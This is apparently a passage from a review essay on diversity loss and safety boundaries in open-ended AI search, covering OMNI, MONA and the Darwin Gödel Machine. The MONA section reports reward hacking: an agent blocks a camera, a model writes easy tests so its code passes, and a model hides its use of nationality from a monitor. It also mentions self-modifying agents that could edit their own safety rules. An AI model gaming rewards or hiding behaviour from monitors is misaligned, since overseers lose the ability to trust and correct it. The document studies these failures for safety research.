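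*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found no consistent benefit from the probabilities on simple questions with many answers. When GPT-4o listed up to 100 answers, it covered 92.8 per cent of the possibilities without the probabilities and 87.2 per cent with them. A small Llama model covered 92.4 per cent without them and 93.8 per cent with them.

The success of these prompts shows that training hides some variety without erasing it. After DPO, Tulu's poems kept 23.8 per cent of the base model's variety when a user asked for one poem at a time, and 66.8 per cent with Verbalized Sampling. Models asked to name an American state mostly answer California or Texas, but when Claude 4 Sonnet listed states with probabilities, the probabilities roughly matched each state's frequency in a large collection of web text.

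Zhang and colleagues also prove that such a prompt can recover the base model's distribution. The proof sets the stated probabilities equal to the base model's and shows that sampling from them then reproduces that distribution. This shows what a model could report, but not whether its reports are accurate.

Some of the loss also remains despite prompting. Tulu's poems still lacked a third of the base model's variety, and Springer and colleagues found that asking for several stories in one conversation narrowed but did not close the gap with the base models. Karouzos and colleagues go further and conclude that nothing done at the time of use can fix the collapse. They base this on finding that Think's answers stayed just as uniform when they made it skip its reasoning. They did not ask it for several answers at once, so their finding doesn't contradict the results for Verbalized Sampling.

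Someone running a search can still use the hidden variety if they know to ask for it, but people who ask ordinary questions will keep getting the common answer.

### Too narrow compared with what?

A base model is a questionable standard because some of its variety comes from wrong answers. On six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues compared the loss of variety among all answers with the loss among correct ones. When models followed instructions about format, 83 per cent of the loss remained after the researchers removed wrong answers. The share was 57 to 64 per cent in mathematics, 38 per cent on one set of programming problems and under 10 per cent on another, where nearly all the lost variety was in wrong answers. Stories can't be marked right or wrong, so this method can't show how much of their lost variety was worth keeping.

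A model's variety can also be compared with people's, and by that standard a model can be too varied. Skobelev and colleagues calculated the chance that two answers to the same question coincide. For probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, that chance is $0.25+0.09+0.04=0.38$. Its inverse, about 2.6, is the number of equally likely choices that would give the same chance. The typicality example with $\alpha=\beta$ raises the chance to 0.50, which is equivalent to two equally likely choices.

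Skobelev and colleagues compared four small instruction-tuned models with people who had answered three large opinion surveys. Three of the models gave matching answers 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people did. On programming problems, the ratios were 0.74 to 1.64, so at least one model's solutions were more varied than those of human programmers. Training the models further to imitate human answers moved them closer to the human level of variety, whether they had started above or below it. Springer and colleagues found that training on more examples made models narrower. The two results are compatible if the examples differ, since survey answers contain the disagreement of a whole population and instruction data mostly show one polished way to respond. Neither study trained models on preferences, so we can't tell from them whether DPO could ever make models more varied than people.

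A model's writing may narrow without its judgement narrowing too. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) tested two open model families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, at each stage of training, both on writing short stories and on judging pairs of stories. The trained models' stories were more predictable to a base model from the other family, by 7 to 9 per cent for OLMo-2 and 24 to 25 per cent for Zephyr. Nearly all of that change came during imitation training, and DPO added nothing to it.

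The same models hardly changed as judges. When they chose the better of two stories, their estimated preference for the more predictable one grew by less than one percentage point. The test used only ten writing prompts, so the true increase could be about five points for the pairs of stories that differed most. This is mildly reassuring for a search with AI judges like the one that bred pictures, because a model that writes clichés won't necessarily reward them.

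Asking the judges about creativity worked much worse. Nik Khah and Bahreini tested whether they could tell a story from the same words in random order. Every model passed when asked which text was better. When asked which was more creative, both base models passed but every trained model failed, and one of the trained models chose the scrambled words 87 per cent of the time. Small trained models like these would be poor at steering a search towards originality, though not because they favour predictable text.

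### What a narrower model would cost a search

Training for quality doesn't have to narrow a model. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with a reward that resembles novelty search. The model answers each prompt in six numbered roles. An answer earns a bonus for its distance from the closest of the other five, but only if its quality passes a threshold based on the original model's answers, a requirement similar to Lehman and Stanley's minimal criterion. When asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, the trained model gave 40 different shades and the original gave 18. The trained model's average score on general ability tests also rose by 10.3 percentage points. But the reward compares only the current six answers and keeps no archive of earlier ones.

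Karouzos and colleagues come closest to measuring the harm from lost variety. They had each model answer a question 16 times and took the most common answer. Such voting helps only if a model's attempts differ. A model that always gets the same half of the questions right, and repeats the same wrong answers on the rest, gains nothing, while one that is right half the time on every question, with scattered errors, gains a lot. On a set of algebra problems, RL-Zero and Think without its reasoning were both right about 49 per cent of the time on a single attempt. Voting added 15 points for RL-Zero, whose correct answers were twice as varied as Think's, and 7 for Think.

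That is a real loss, measured between two equally accurate models, although forcing Think to skip its reasoning puts it in a situation it wasn't trained for. In ordinary use, Think still scored higher despite being the narrower model. On school arithmetic, voting raised the base model's score from 56 per cent to about 80, while Think scored 93 per cent with a single answer.

Voting also stops after one round of answers, whereas the stepping-stone argument is about searches that build on earlier results. None of these studies ran such a search, so none shows that mode collapse has prevented a later discovery. *Forty Shades of Blue* cites scientific discovery as a reason to want variety, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that varied answers could help a model explore during further training, which are both reasons to run such a search.

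## Keeping exploration within what people approve: safety and cost

Losing some variety may be worthwhile if it keeps a search away from harmful results. A Picbreeder user who breeds an ugly picture loses a few seconds, but a program that writes software or controls a robot can produce something dangerous. Researchers disagree about how tightly people can restrain an open-ended search before it stops discovering things.

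### The dispute over control and creativity

In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) illustrate a tension between control and creativity with two imagined societies trying to develop the same technology. In one, researchers follow any interest and share everything they find. In the other, a central agency decides what scientists work on and what they may tell each other. The first may discover new weapons along with its other discoveries, and the second may make very little progress. Ecoffet and colleagues do not claim to know which arrangement gives the most benefit for the least risk.

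They think control is harder in open-ended search because the designer's influence is indirect. A designer who wants an accurate classifier can reward accuracy, but one who wants an open-ended search to produce intelligence has to guess which incentives will lead there, as survival and reproduction did in evolution. If the search produces agents that learn, they also acquire goals of their own. For example, humans eat because they are hungry, not because they want more descendants, and many now eat too much.

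Gaps between what a search rewards and what it produces are not always bad. Ecoffet and colleagues argue that nearly everything of moral worth in human life, including art and justice, came from going beyond what evolution rewarded. A search whose products never departed from its incentives might be easier to control but produce less of value. Human intervention in nature has also had mixed results. Breeders made foxes tame within 30 generations, but the cane toads released in Australia to control a pest did great ecological damage and left the pest unaffected.

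*Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) argues that guidance suited to an early stage may stop working as the system changes, so people have to keep updating it. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) argues that AI needs open-endedness to surpass people, but treats safety as a minimum requirement and recommends developing the two together. Despite their titles, the papers differ mainly in emphasis, since neither defends an unsafe system. A boundary that excludes the dangers may also exclude discoveries, depending on where it lies.

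### OMNI: a language model decides what is worth learning

A robot in a kitchen could spend forever learning to arrange the cutlery in slightly different ways. Each arrangement is new and learnable, so a reward for novelty or for learning would keep encouraging it. In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) use this example to argue that an open-ended search also needs a sense of what is interesting. They think formulas for measuring interest fail because a search finds trivial ways to satisfy them. Instead, they use a language model to judge what is interesting, since it has learned from text in which people write about what interests or bores them.

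The program first weights each task by learning progress, which is how much the agent's success rate has recently changed. The language model is given the tasks the agent already does well and predicts which of the others people would find interesting. The program multiplies the weights of the rest by 0.001. Suppose ten tasks show equal progress and nine are trivial variations of the tenth. The language model's predictions would raise the share of time the agent spends practising the tenth task from 10 to 99 per cent.

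Zhang and colleagues tested this in three simulated worlds. Crafter is a two-dimensional version of Minecraft in which an agent gathers materials and makes tools. The researchers treated 15 of its tasks as interesting and added 90 boring ones, such as collecting two to ten pieces of wood, and 1,023 that the agent always failed. BabyAI is a grid world with written instructions, and AI2-THOR is a realistic kitchen, where the language model also invented the tasks. The table gives the median number of tasks learned over ten runs. A task counted as learned once the agent's success rate reached 20 per cent in the first two worlds or 60 per cent in the kitchen.

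| World | Random choice | Learning progress | OMNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter, 15 interesting tasks | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| Crafter, all tasks | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| BabyAI, all 1,364 tasks | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| AI2-THOR | 0 | 2 | 13 |

OMNI's agents hardly practised the boring Crafter tasks, yet they learned about 68 of them, compared with about 46 for agents guided by learning progress alone. An agent that reliably finds wood can presumably also collect four pieces, so agents lose little by neglecting a task when another task teaches the same skill.

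The experiment is a weaker test of taste than it looks, because Zhang and colleagues decided which Crafter tasks were boring and made them by repeating, combining or rewording the interesting ones. The language model did almost as well as an oracle given the intended answers, so it can recognise repetition. Nobody tested whether it would reject a dull task that a later skill depends on. In the kitchen, the random tasks could require up to ten conditions in sequence, and each method was tested only on tasks that had already come up, so part of OMNI's lead there probably reflects easier tasks.

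Zhang and colleagues also expect any model of what is interesting to develop faults once a search optimises against it. They suggest refitting it with new human judgements as often as necessary, which would let the criterion change. A successor, *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), uses a language model to judge whether each newly invented task is interestingly new compared with the most similar ones in an archive. A task must pass this test to be accepted, whereas the first version still gave boring tasks a small chance of being practised.

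### MONA: approval of where a step leads

Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the designer would not want. Developers usually notice the bad behaviour and change the reward. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose a training method, MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), for cases where nobody notices.

Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action at step $i$ with all the rewards that follow it, while MONA credits it with only two terms:

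$$\text{ordinary: }\ \sum_{j\ge i}\gamma^{\,j-i}r_j \qquad\qquad \text{MONA: }\ r^I_i+r^A_i$$

Here $\gamma$ discounts later rewards, $r^I$ is the immediate reward, and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing the outcome. A step that is useful only for setting up a later trick therefore earns nothing extra, unless it also looks good to the overseer.

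One of the three test tasks is a small grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent should push one box into the hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects this. If the agent blocks the camera with a box, it can deliver both. Each delivery adds 1 to the reward and each move subtracts 0.01. If the intended route took 10 moves and blocking the camera took 30, the rewards would be 0.90 and 1.70, so an agent that plans far enough ahead would block the camera. Under MONA, pushing a box towards the camera loses 0.01 and gains no approval from an overseer who wants one box in the hole.

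The other two tasks used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from Google. In one, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and earned a reward if they were valid and correct, then wrote code and earned more if the code passed them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it wrote correct tests that were too easy. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on separate, better tests. With MONA, the measured reward was lower and the code was better. Both methods used the same rewards and differed only in how far back they credited those rewards to earlier steps.

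In the third task, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the rewritten text. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while income minus expenses predicted it only 70 per cent of the time. The model with ordinary training scored higher than is possible without using nationality, although a monitor found almost no mention of nationality. In one example, it described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, that model's performance dropped sharply. The MONA model's performance did not change and was about the best possible without knowing nationality.

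MONA earned less measured reward in these tasks, but the designers did not want the model to earn the reward it lost. None of the tasks contained a good strategy that the overseer could not foresee, so the experiments do not show how many discoveries MONA would lose. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this possible loss with AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder but turned out to be brilliant. They think such a move would be difficult or impossible to learn with MONA, because it depended on foresight that surprised people. The same could be true of AlphaGo Zero's unfamiliar openings. The rules of Go define winning exactly, so a surprising move that wins is a good one. When the reward is imperfect, a surprising strategy that scores well may be a discovery or may exploit an error in the reward, and people may be unable to tell which.

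MONA does not limit an agent to what people can do themselves. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval equals the later results an expert would get on average from each position, a perfectly trained MONA agent does at least as well as the expert. People can also often recognise a good plan they could not have made, just as most can recognise a backflip without being able to do one.

Overseers are also more likely to approve stepping stones if they judge a step by its prospects rather than by how much they like it. In the row of six points, an overseer who could see the whole row would approve of moving to C and D despite their low scores, because they lead to F. The Foldit player who raised a protein's energy to swap its strands made a similar judgement. But the stepping-stone argument is mainly about steps whose use nobody foresees, and an agent trained with MONA has no reason to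 take those.

Developers can loosen the limit by letting the agent count actual rewards over more steps. In the camera task, this made the trick more likely but helped when the overseer's estimates were poor. Even with very inaccurate estimates, some settings produced the intended behaviour. Basing approval on results was riskier. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues based it on what happened when a frozen copy of the model finished the job, and the model again made hidden use of nationality. Eterna's laboratory tests could save an odd design by showing that it worked, but under MONA later results cannot correct an overseer who undervalued a step.

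The method does not prevent hacks that fit into one step, such as code that lists the expected test answers. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought developers probably did not need the method yet and advised improving monitoring first. AI agents left their intended bounds in several incidents in 2026, so that advice may need to be reconsidered.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine: weaker parents in a self-modifying search

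A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are impractical, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with tests. The system starts with a coding agent, a program that lets a language model run commands and edit files. In each of 80 rounds, an agent writes a modified version of its own code, and the system tests that version on programming problems. The language model stays the same.

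A new version enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, however few problems it solves. On the SWE-bench problems, which come from real software projects, about 51 per cent of new versions passed. The chance that an archived agent becomes a parent is proportional to

$$w=\frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-0.5)}}\times\frac{1}{1+n}$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of problems it solves and $n$ is the number of its working children. An agent that solves half the problems and has nine children gets a weight of 0.050. One that solves a fifth of them and has no children gets 0.047, so it is almost as likely to be chosen. No agent's weight falls to zero because of a low score.

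Zhang and colleagues compared the full system with versions that lacked one part. Polyglot is a second set of problems, in several programming languages.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Starting agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |

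Removing the archive hurt performance most, but this comparison exaggerates what an archive adds. The version without one always built on its latest working agent, even if that agent was worse than its parent, so one bad change could hold back every later agent. Always choosing the best agent is closer to selection by strict ranking. Allowing weaker parents as well scored about 10 percentage points higher on SWE-bench and 8 higher on Polyglot than always choosing the best.

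These gaps are probably real, though the evidence is limited. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7 per cent with a standard deviation of 2.3, but Zhang and colleagues give only one figure for each reduced version. The Polyglot score in the table covers 50 problems, so an 8-point gap amounts to four problems. On the complete Polyglot set, the best agent solved 30.7 per cent.

The ancestry of the best SWE-bench agent gives more direct evidence. At rounds 4 and 56, an ancestor scored below its parent, but the line later produced an agent better than all its predecessors. A search that kept only improvements would have discarded both ancestors. Part of each dip may be noise, because the same agent can score differently on a second test, and the search might have reached the same result by another route. Still, like the swapped strand in Foldit, both ancestors were low-scoring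 steps in a line that succeeded.

This search ranked agents by the problems they solved, not by human taste. Its safeguards were separate from its entry rule. Zhang and colleagues ran the agents in isolated environments with time limits, monitored the changes and reported no sign of harmful behaviour. The archive helped with control as well as discovery, because people could use it to trace every modification and return to an earlier version.

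The agents could not change how the archive worked or how the system chose parents. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes later systems, including one called Hyperagents, that can edit the procedure by which they modify themselves. Such a system could also change any safety rule inside that procedure. Another successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, changes how the search values its agents. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), it evaluates an agent's whole clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants, so a weak agent can get credit if its descendants do well.

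### A veto and a ranking by taste

The entry rule of the Darwin Gödel Machine is a veto that rejects agents that cannot continue the search and does not rank the rest, like the minimal criterion that Lehman and Stanley proposed. A veto can let every candidate through, whereas a ranking by taste always places some below others, even when all are good.

Suppose a discovery depends on ten forms in a row, and how much people like a form is unrelated to its usefulness. If a ranking keeps the better-liked half of the candidates each time, the chance that all ten forms survive is $0.5^{10}$, or about 0.1 per cent. If a veto instead rejects the 5 per cent that people find unacceptable, the chance is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60 per cent. The real difference would be smaller, because a search usually has more than one route to a discovery and successive forms resemble each other. Even a mild veto makes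 long routes less likely to survive. Under the same assumptions, the chance falls to about 8 per cent for 50 forms in a row.

How much a veto restricts exploration depends heavily on its threshold. In the row of six points, a veto on scores below 2 rejects nothing, while a veto on scores below 3 rejects D and makes F unreachable. People asked to reject anything unacceptable may also reject ideas that are merely strange.

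When the judge is unsure about an unexplained step, a rule that rejects only known harms lets it through, while MONA withholds approval. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, as Zhang and colleagues summarise it, defines a system as open-ended if an observer finds its products both novel and learnable. Move 37 fits this definition because players understood it after the game, but an overseer who had to understand it beforehand would have rejected it. Waiting until afterwards to understand an action is harmless in a board game but could be disastrous with a robot or a weapon.

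A veto on single steps does not guard against harmful sequences of steps. In the programming task, the easy tests were valid and correct, and they did harm only in combination with the code that followed. A veto also catches only what the judge can detect, as the monitor in the loan task showed. (Farquhar and colleagues once accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model still hid them, so the hiding did not depend on the penalty.) If the judge has to test a candidate before rejecting it, the test itself may do the damage.

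A veto also doesn't guide the search, so using only a veto can fill the archive with harmless but uninteresting candidates. OMNI's weights address that problem without discarding anything completely. One sensible combination would veto a narrow set of harmful candidates and favor interesting ones among the rest, while leaving every remaining candidate some chance of being selected.

### Measuring both effects on one system

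None of these experiments measured both safety and lost discoveries. OMNI had no dangerous tasks, MONA had no valuable strategy that looked bad to the overseer, and the Darwin Gödel Machine did not compare safety rules.

Ecoffet and colleagues propose a benchmark called selective discovery, in which the researcher marks some cells of a MAP-Elites grid as wanted and others as forbidden. The search must find good results for the wanted cells without ever discovering high-scoring ones in the forbidden cells. In a simpler version, a novelty search must find as many new behaviours as possible without testing a robot that hits a wall.

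Researchers could compare boundaries by running the same search with none, with a veto, with a ranking and with approval of prospects, giving each run the same amount of computation. They would count the forbidden cells entered and the wanted cells filled. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest running a search for a while, then splitting it into copies that continue with different random numbers. If only half the copies had a boundary, researchers could separate its effect from luck.

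Researchers could add an honest shortcut to the camera task, one that looks pointless to the overseer. The share of runs in which MONA missed it would measure the loss that Farquhar and colleagues could only illustrate with Go. Researchers could also keep rejected candidates in an isolated environment and breed from them. If few produced anything both safe and useful, the boundary would have excluded little of value.

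Showing that a boundary is safe takes many runs. If 20 runs never enter a forbidden cell, the true share of runs that would enter one could still be as high as 14 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. Lowering that limit to 1 per cent takes about 300 clean runs. Zhang and colleagues estimate that one run of their system on SWE-bench costs $22,000, so 300 would cost $6.6 million. Starting with mazes and grid worlds would be much cheaper.
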